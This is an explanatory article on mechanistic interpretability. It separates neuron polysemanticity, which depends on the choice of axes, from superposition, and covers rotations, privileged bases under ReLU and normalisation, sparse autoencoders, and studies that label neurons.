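# Polysemanticity and superposition: which depends on the choice of basis, and what follows for measuring superposition

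## Activations, neurons and feature directions

Polysemanticity and superposition are terms from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain trained neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. A layer is in superposition when it stores more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. Researchers observed polysemanticity first, then proposed superposition to explain it. The explanation became so popular that, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, many researchers and grantmakers treat the two as the same thing. They differ because polysemanticity depends on the axes used to describe a layer, so rotating those axes can create or remove polysemanticity but not superposition.

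### The activation vector and its axes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, h. If h has m entries, it defines a point in m-dimensional space, much as two numbers define a point on a map. Each neuron is one entry of h, and so corresponds to one axis of the space.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about generating images that strongly activate chosen parts of a vision network, set out this picture and asked why the axes should mean more than any other direction. One earlier study had found random directions about as meaningful as neurons, while another had found neurons interpretable more often. The article reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. Some architectures make the neuron axes special, in which case researchers speak of a privileged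 basis, but a neuron in the sense of a coordinate exists either way.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples. Each feature takes a value on each input, in the simplest case 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human would find understandable, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the last, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The definition matters here because superposition is a claim about how many features a network represents, and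 people who define features differently will count different numbers of them.

### Features as directions

The usual working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If a layer represents d features, feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, which is itself a list of m numbers, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

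h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d = Wf

Here f is the list of the d feature values, and W is a table with m rows and d columns whose i-th column is wᵢ. The notation follows the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). For a French text that mentions a dog, the activation vector would be the French direction plus the dog direction plus the contributions of any other active features. Only this final addition is linear. Detecting a dog in a picture takes many nonlinear steps, and the equation describes how the activation vector represents the result.

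The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features this way, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them this way. The strong version has counterexamples: some language models place the days of the week around a circle, and one recurrent network used a concentric, onion-like code for a word's position in the sequence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features over a useful range.

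Whether a network's code looks linear also depends on which features one looks for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment that fitted linear probes to a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, chosen to predict some property. The probes distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 per cent accuracy, but "black stone" from "white stone" with only 62–75 per cent, which on its own would have suggested a nonlinear code. So h = Wf describes many features reasonably well but is wrong for some, and a claim about the number of directions in a layer covers only the features that fit this equation.

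### What a change of axes alters

Suppose there are two neurons and two features, with feature 1 along the first axis and feature 2 along the second, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Neuron 1 then has the value f₁ and neuron 2 has the value f₂, so each neuron responds to only one feature.

Now turn both directions by 45°. They become w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron now carries a mixture of f₁ and f₂. If the two features are unrelated, both neurons have become polysemantic. Yet the directions still meet at a right angle and there are still two of them in two dimensions. The layer has lost no information either, since adding the two neurons' values and multiplying by 0.71 gives back f₁. Shi and colleagues use this same example to explain why they define superposition on the feature directions and not on the neurons. (Turning the axes 45° the other way, with the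 directions held still, produces exactly the same numbers.)

Here, "rotation" means any change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles, including reflections. Invertible linear maps are more general. They can always be undone, but they may stretch or skew the space. For example, a shear that adds the second coordinate to the first leaves w₁ at (1, 0) and moves w₂ from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The two directions are no longer perpendicular, but both features can still be recovered because f₂ is the value of neuron 2, and f₁ is the value of neuron 1 minus that of neuron 2.

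| | Original axes | After a 45° rotation | After a shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | f₁ | 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
| Neuron 2 | f₂ | 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ | f₂ |
| Angle between w₁ and w₂ | 90° | 90° | 45° |
| Lengths of w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.41 |
| Rows of WᵀW | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 2) |

The last row of the table shows the d × d Gram matrix, WᵀW, which captures the lengths of all the feature directions and the angles between them. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of wᵢ and wⱼ, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a direction. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two directions' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when the directions are perpendicular.

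A rotation Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It turns W into QW and leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. For a general invertible map A, the factor AᵀA does not cancel, so the entries of the Gram matrix change.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Rotations preserve lengths and angles. Uniform scaling changes lengths but preserves angles. Invertible linear maps in general can change both, but they preserve the number of independent directions. They argue that any claim about a representation should state which of these transformations only redescribe it, because a measurement that changes under one of those does not describe the representation itself.

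The sheared example also shows that a feature can be written along one direction and read along another. The layer writes feature 1 along (1, 0), but the weights that read it back are (1, −1), which is perpendicular to w₂. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same point with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions are not perpendicular. Each feature's probe still recovers it perfectly, because the probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Overlap between two directions therefore doesn't have to impair a linear readout, as long as suitable probes exist.

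Three feature directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, but they can sit at 120° to one another, which makes every off-diagonal entry of their Gram matrix −½. Reading feature 1 along its own direction then gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The last two terms are interference, the error that other active features cause. Rotating the plane leaves the off-diagonal entries at −½. A skewing map can change them but cannot make them all zero, and no set of linear probes will return all three features exactly for every combination of values. The formal definitions of superposition build in different ways on this problem of having more features than dimensions.

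### Sparse autoencoders

W is known from the start in these examples, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate the feature directions from activation vectors alone. Much of the later evidence relies on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each value by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, as well as the use of many nonzero values at once. The learned directions form a dictionary, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons, and a few entries are enough to describe any one input.

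Some of these entries have a clear meaning. Lee and colleagues cite one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

An SAE does not depend on the neuron axes the way polysemanticity does. The analysis by Yao and colleagues implies that rotating the activations and the dictionary together changes neither the feature values nor the reconstruction error. A general invertible map can keep the values but changes the error, because the error is a length.

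The number of entries in the dictionary is still a poor estimate of the number of features. The researcher chooses that number, and Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split one feature of the network into several entries and still score well. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A dictionary of 16,000 entries for a layer of 1,000 neurons therefore does not establish that the layer has 16,000 features, or even that it has more features than neurons.

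### How the two words entered the field

Early observations of polysemantic neurons came from vision networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) described a channel, a group of units that apply the same detector across an image, which responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket. The nine images that activated it most contained no flowers, so anyone who looked only at those would have missed the response to flowers. Two years later, *Feature Visualization* showed a neuron in an image classifier that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) credits that article and a 2016 study by Nguyen and colleagues as perhaps the first to identify such neurons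 explicitly. Neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) called these neurons polysemantic. The researchers had found a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that detected cars and apparently nothing else. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this spreading superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two do not appear together. They observed a feature distributed across neurons that also had other functions, but they inferred that this served to fit in more features, as their word "presumably" indicates. The distribution alone does not establish this, since a 45° rotation also spreads features across neurons without fitting in any more.

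Elhage and colleagues then narrowed "superposition" to its present meaning, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, and showed that it can occur. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept two of them at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. They offered superposition as one explanation of polysemantic neurons in real networks, but said it was unclear how far the small models generalise.

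Both words had earlier uses, which may have added to the confusion. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. They found that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the physical act). They recovered those senses with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, a forerunner of SAEs. They described the senses as lying in "linear superposition", meaning a weighted sum. Physicists use the word similarly, for a state that does not line up with the axes of measurement. The two features turned by 45° would be in superposition in that older sense, but not in the sense that interpretability researchers now use.

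Neurons that respond to many unrelated things are often taken as evidence of superposition, meaning that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions, but they don't prove it. Even in a layer with two neurons and only two features, both neurons can respond to both features. Real networks may still have superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two but predicts that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe, and it gives no concrete case of a real model that shows one without the other. The difference matters in practice because some rotation will give every feature its own axis if the layer holds no more features than dimensions and their directions are perpendicular. If the layer holds more features than dimensions, no rotation can do this. Finding out whether a layer has superposition therefore requires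 measuring something other than how many things each neuron responds to.

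## Polysemanticity: a fact about neurons in a given coordinate system

In the equation h = Wf, each column of W is a feature direction and each row belongs to a neuron. Row k lists the weight that every feature has on neuron k, whose value on a given input is

hₖ = Wₖ₁f₁ + Wₖ₂f₂ + Wₖ₃f₃ + …

Neuron k is polysemantic if two or more unrelated features have sizeable weights in this row, and monosemantic if only one feature does. "Sizeable" and "unrelated" are not mathematical terms, and much of the disagreement about real neurons is about what those two words mean.

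The weight Wₖᵢ is the inner product of wᵢ with the k-th axis, which is the component of the feature direction along that axis. A neuron is polysemantic when two unrelated feature directions both have large components along its axis. The same directions have different components along another axis. A rotation Q turns each column of W as a whole but replaces each row with a weighted sum of all the old rows, so a statement about one row holds only for the axes in use.

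### Turning two features through an angle

Take the two features from before, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and turn both directions by an angle θ. They become w₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and w₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ), and the two neurons now have the values

h₁ = cos θ · f₁ − sin θ · f₂

h₂ = sin θ · f₁ + cos θ · f₂

| | 0° | 15° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | f₁ | 0.97f₁ − 0.26f₂ | 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ |
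| Neuron 2 | f₂ | 0.26f₁ + 0.97f₂ | 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ |
| Share of neuron 1's variance that comes from f₂ | 0% | 7% | 50% |
| Polysemantic if "sizeable" means 0.2 or more? | no | yes | yes |
| Polysemantic if "sizeable" means 0.3 or more? | no | no | yes |
| Inner product of w₁ and w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance row assumes that the two features are independent and have equal variance. At 15° the label depends entirely on the cut-off, and no property of the layer gives a reason to choose 0.2 over 0.3.

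Turning the values back recovers both features:

f₁ = cos θ · h₁ + sin θ · h₂

f₂ = −sin θ · h₁ + cos θ · h₂

Suppose f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1. At 15° the neurons have the values 1.67 and 1.48. Then 0.97 × 1.67 + 0.26 × 1.48 gives 2 again, apart from rounding, and −0.26 × 1.67 + 0.97 × 1.48 gives 1. The same works at every angle, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so the rotation loses no information. The two directions also stay perpendicular, as they do under any rotation. (A layer that applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately would compute something different from the turned values, so the network itself may not be indifferent to the rotation.)

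The minus sign in neuron 1 can mislead a researcher who looks only at the highest activations. Suppose that feature values are never negative. At 45°, an input with only feature 1 pushes neuron 1 up, and an input with only feature 2 pushes it down. The researcher will see only feature 1 and call the neuron monosemantic. Neuron 2 goes up for both features, so the researcher will call it polysemantic, although both neurons mix the features in equal proportions. Some researchers avoid this by treating each sign as a separate unit. Nick Cammarata does so in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, where he counts "neuron poles". Neuron 1 at 45° would then have two poles, each responding to one feature.

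A fixed cut-off also fails in wide layers. If 1,000 perpendicular feature directions of length 1 fill a layer of 1,000 neurons, each neuron's squared weights add up to 1. A rotation that spreads the features evenly leaves every weight at about 0.03, so with a cut-off of 0.2, no neuron would count as responding to any feature. "Sizeable" must mean large relative to the neuron's other weights or to its usual range of activation.

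### How researchers assign the label

Nobody knows the true W of a trained network, so researchers judge a neuron by its behaviour. The simplest way is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a common theme. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites typical results that Dreyer and colleagues obtained in 2024 from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and a third to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. A rotation can produce neurons like these, but that doesn't show that one produced these neurons. The 2026 paper therefore goes too far in treating such mixtures as a consequence of how easily one can change axes in linear algebra. It also acknowledges that nonlinear activation functions push networks somewhat towards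 the neuron axes.

Language models have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one neuron that responds to French text and another that fires on six unrelated short word sequences. *NeuronScope* (2026) automates the search for polysemantic neurons. Language-model agents write a broad explanation of the texts that strongly activate a neuron, break it into parts, and group the parts into separate meanings. They then revise the description of each meaning by checking it against the neuron's activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also allows several descriptions for each neuron and adds a score for how diverse they are. An earlier project had labeled one unit of the language model GPT-2 XL "monosemantic", but PRISM described the same unit with a different method and found that it responded to several distinct concepts.

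The earlier project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what activates a neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. A high score means that a short description predicts the neuron's activations well, which many readers take to mean that the neuron has one meaning.

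Another method starts from the concepts. A researcher picks two unrelated concepts, lists the neurons active for each, and counts those on both lists as polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used a more refined way to make such lists, a linear probe limited to a few neurons, which forces it to select the ones that matter most for a given feature. Overlap between lists can mislead, though, for instance when the texts for the two concepts share words.

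All these methods look at what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

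### Judgements hidden in the label

Each of these methods needs a threshold for what counts as a response. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counts any activation above zero, whereas *NeuronScope* counts only large ones. Lower thresholds include more meanings. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period.

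There is some reason to ignore weak activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many "expert" blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But this result comes from a single model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models against the same 2.9 per cent limit. To stay within it, the smallest model in the Gemma 3 family had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent. A threshold that works for one network may therefore discard important activations in another.

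Calling a neuron polysemantic also requires deciding which things are unrelated. A clock face and a combination lock are both round dials with marks around the edge, so the ResNet50 neuron that responds to them and to tall birds could have two meanings or three. Tigges and colleagues accept that the label can depend on what one regards as a single concept, and that seemingly unrelated responses may share a regularity. The label can also depend on the tool used to examine the neuron. Cammarata reports that the Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated functions when examined with a tool that used only the preceding words as context, but a closer look showed that it was often detecting that "boat" came next.

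A neuron is hardest to classify when it tracks a single concept that the observer doesn't know. For example, the activation of a neuron that tracks the entropy of a gas rises both when the gas gets warmer and when two separate gases mix at a constant temperature. An observer who has never studied thermodynamics would see two unrelated triggers and call the neuron polysemantic, although it tracks one quantity. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* noted that a neuron may represent a concept humans have no word for. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, would define features without reference to human concepts. The definition by rows of W would then not depend on the observer's education, but possibly nobody could name the features in a row, let alone decide whether they are related.

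### Counts of well-explained neurons

The best-known count comes from the GPT-2 project, in which Bills and colleagues produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for about 5,200 of them. Cammarata, who started the project, puts this at 1.7 per cent of the neurons, by the project's most generous measure.

A low score has several possible causes, so the other 98 per cent of neurons are not necessarily polysemantic. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans did, and some neurons may have a meaning that is hard to put into a short phrase. In the same year, *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer model and gave its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability. As Cammarata explains, a score of 0 meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron, so it does not show that the neuron has several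 meanings.

High scores are unreliable too. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated on 64 per cent of the words and phrases that fitted their explanations, and only half of all the words and phrases that activated them fitted. A supposed "days of the week" neuron also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The original scores missed such errors because each used ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random, which would seldom include a weaker or rarer meaning. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the extra responses may have been too weak to matter.

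The choice of axes also affected the scores. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147, while directions optimised for explainability averaged 0.718 on the same activation vectors. Because the search selected directions for their scores, the result shows that some directions are far easier to explain than the neurons, but not that a full set of perpendicular axes would be.

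Newer figures suggest that neurons are much less polysemantic. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2–4 per cent remain unexplained. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's circuits by what the circuits compute. Most neurons had only one group, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest, though some neurons were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

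The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things, so they do not show that the share of monosemantic neurons has risen. The older figure counts whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, each of which needs a description that predicts half of its variance. The newer one counts single poles in a different model, which need only have one main function, often with minor related ones. Cammarata says this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent is a share of cases, so it does not rule out neurons that add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others. Even so, the newer work makes it hard to maintain that neurons in current language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures.

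### Random directions

If polysemanticity belongs to an axis, the same test can be applied to axes that are not neurons. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using the final layer of BERT, a language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. They took sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron or random direction, annotators read the ten sentences from one collection that scored highest along it and looked for a shared pattern. Some sets contained ten randomly drawn sentences instead, and the annotators did not know which.

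Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons (80 per cent), 27 of 33 random directions (82 per cent) and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14 per cent). So the patterns were real, but they were no more common among neurons than among random directions. They also changed with the source of the text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the Quora questions were about the meaning of song titles, those from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, and those from the novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. On average, a neuron showed about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so a researcher with only one collection could easily have called a neuron monosemantic when the other three would have made it look polysemantic.

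Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along almost any axis therefore tend to be close to each other and have something in common, even if the model doesn't use that axis. So a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron represents the concept they share. However, the samples were small and came mainly from one layer of one model. *Feature Visualization* had found that random directions in a vision network were interpretable less often than neurons, so the equality in BERT may not hold for layers whose architecture gives the neuron axes a special role.

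## When the neuron axes are special

The network's own computation singles out the neuron axes in some layers, but in others the choice of axes is arbitrary. Latitude and longitude differ in the same way, since the Earth's rotation fixes the poles but the zero of longitude runs through Greenwich only by convention. Turning the axes can create or remove polysemanticity, so in layers where the axes are arbitrary, the label may describe only the researcher's choice of coordinates.

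Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether an individual coordinate is interpretable in a layer without a privileged basis.

### Layers whose axes are arbitrary

Suppose that a network multiplies each word's embedding, h, by a table of weights V. Now multiply every embedding by an invertible map M and replace V with VM⁻¹. The next layer receives

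(VM⁻¹)(Mh) = Vh

so it computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate of the embedding has changed. There is one such network for every invertible M. A researcher who finds that the fifth coordinate is polysemantic has learned something about one of these versions, but another version with the same behaviour may have a monosemantic fifth coordinate.

The same argument nearly works for a transformer's residual stream, the running total that carries information from block to block. Each block reads from the stream through one table of weights and adds its result back through another, so M and M⁻¹ can cancel in the same way. But most transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, which complicates the argument. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activation vector by its root-mean-square size, which is proportional to its length.

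In two dimensions, a normalisation that divides by length turns (5, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 5) into (0, 1). If M doubles the first coordinate, (5, 0) becomes (10, 0), which also normalises to (1, 0). Undoing the doubling then gives (0.5, 0), half of what the original network had. But (0, 5) still comes out as (0, 1). Because the error depends on the input, no fixed change to the later weights can correct it. A rotation doesn't cause this problem because it preserves length. Normalisation therefore narrows the freedom to change basis from all invertible maps to rotations, plus an overall rescaling that the normalisation cancels.

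Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that any rotation of the residual stream leaves the output of an RMSNorm transformer unchanged, provided that every weight matrix that writes to the stream includes the rotation and every matrix that reads from it includes the inverse. They used this to compress models by rotating the stream onto the directions in which it varies most and deleting the coordinates that varied least. Llama-2 70B could lose up to 25 per cent of its parameters and keep 99 per cent of its performance on their tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to make language models easier to store at low numerical precision. Neither method would work if the computation depended on a particular choice of residual coordinates.

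However, RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, called a gain, and gains do treat the axes separately. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the gains into the neighbouring weights, which doesn't change what the network computes. They treat LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, similarly. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which changes to the coordinates still preserve the output if the gains are left in place. In an RMSNorm model, the coordinates can only be reordered and have their signs flipped individually, while in a LayerNorm model they can be reordered but their signs must all be flipped together. Sweeney applied random permitted changes to seven models, and their output scores moved by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses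 LayerNorm, moved its scores by 105.8.

These tighter limits come from the way the model stores its parameters. If the gains are folded into the neighbouring weights, every rotation is allowed again, and the model still computes the same function. Even under the tighter limits, coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that behaves identically, so a coordinate's number and sign mean nothing by themselves.

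### Why a ReLU singles out the axes

A typical block reads from the residual stream, computes with a layer of neurons, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and writes the result back to the stream. The MLP multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by another table. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

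Some changes of coordinates can be made before a ReLU and undone after it without changing the result. If two neurons swap places before the ReLU, swapping them back afterwards gives the original result. If one neuron's value doubles before the ReLU, halving it afterwards does the same. A sign flip can't be undone this way, because the ReLU leaves 1 unchanged but turns −1 into 0, and flipping the sign of 0 doesn't recover the 1.

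Rotating a vector, applying a ReLU and rotating back can also give a different result from applying the ReLU alone. For example, a ReLU sends (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° anticlockwise first gives about (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves this vector unchanged because neither entry is negative, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The table repeats the calculation for three more inputs.

| Input | ReLU alone | Rotate by 45°, apply ReLU, rotate back |
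|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last two rows, the ordinary layer gives different outputs for (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the rotated layer outputs (0, 0) for both, so no later weights can recover the difference. Rotating the axes of a ReLU layer therefore changes what the network computes, whereas rotating a word embedding only changes its coordinates. Many current language models use smoother functions than the ReLU, such as SiLU, but these also act on each neuron separately.

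A single transformer contains both kinds of axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a rotation of the residual stream need not commute with the nonlinearity, because the block's input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity. The rotation therefore leaves the MLP neurons' values unchanged.

| Where the coordinates are | Changes that leave the network's output the same |
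|---|---|
| Word embedding followed directly by weights | Any invertible linear map |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded into the weights | Any rotation, and an overall rescaling |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, separate unequal gains | Reordering and sign flips |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm in its usual form | Reordering, and one sign flip of all coordinates |
| Layer with a ReLU | Reordering, and positive rescaling of each neuron |

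The ReLU also makes it useful for features to line up with neurons. If feature 1 lies along the first axis and feature 2 along the second, the layer can cut off weak or negative values of one without changing the other. If we rotate both directions by 45°, each neuron receives a mixture of the two features, so whether feature 1 gets through depends on the value of feature 2.

Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as encouraging features to align with neurons without guaranteeing it. A later layer may depend on whether f₁ exceeds f₂, in which case a neuron that computes f₁ − f₂ is useful. A layer with more features than neurons also cannot give each feature its own axis. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how closely features align with neurons in a trained network.

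### Random directions and rotated image features

Early experiments on image networks seemed to show that the neuron axes are not special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images with the highest values along a neuron's axis, then did the same for random directions. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Results looked similar in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron axes were no better than random ones for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lay in the space as a whole.

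However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found in BERT that the top examples along almost any direction can have something in common.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each neuron matched a concept instead of relying on visual impressions. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. The neuron's score for a concept was the overlap between the marked area and the concept's area, divided by their union. They counted a neuron as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and a layer's total was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

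They then took an AlexNet trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts, randomly rotated the 256 neuron axes of its last convolutional layer, and scored the new axes. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions, as the 2013 result suggested, the number should have stayed about the same.

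The rest of the network could begin by undoing the rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked whether a network could learn from rotated features. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that had 50.3 per cent accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original features and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. They repeated the rotation test ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, and interpretability dropped in both.

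The two lines of work used the same type of network, so their results probably differ because they used different measures. A handful of top images can make a direction look like a better detector than it is. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for one mixed direction looked like those of a consistent detector of heads, but the direction scored lower across the whole dataset than the best single neuron.

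Neurons also seem to matter more than random directions to what a network does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared removing single neurons with removing random directions. The damage from removing a neuron was more concentrated on the recognition of particular classes, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

How well features line up with the neuron axes also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which brings each neuron's activations to a common scale. It was about as accurate as the ordinary versions (50.5 per cent against about 50 per cent) but had far fewer interpretable neurons. Their intuition was that the common scale makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. The result shows that a ReLU on every neuron is not enough to ensure alignment.

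The number of detected concepts doesn't measure how many features a layer has. Each neuron receives only its best label, so a neuron that detects both dogs and cars contributes one concept, and the total for a layer of 256 neurons can never exceed 256. The rotation test shows this most clearly, since it cut the total by 80 per cent without changing the number of feature directions. The size of that drop also doesn't show whether a layer has superposition. A layer with 256 features, each on its own neuron, would lose most of its detectors under a random rotation. It would also lose most of them if it had a thousand weaker features spread across the neurons, but only then would it have superposition.

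### Special axes in the residual stream

The researcher Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other. But the argument from M and M⁻¹ implies that the residual stream should have no special axes. If a network places its features in arbitrary directions, each feature should spread over many coordinates, and no coordinate should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these large values in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, and 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer.

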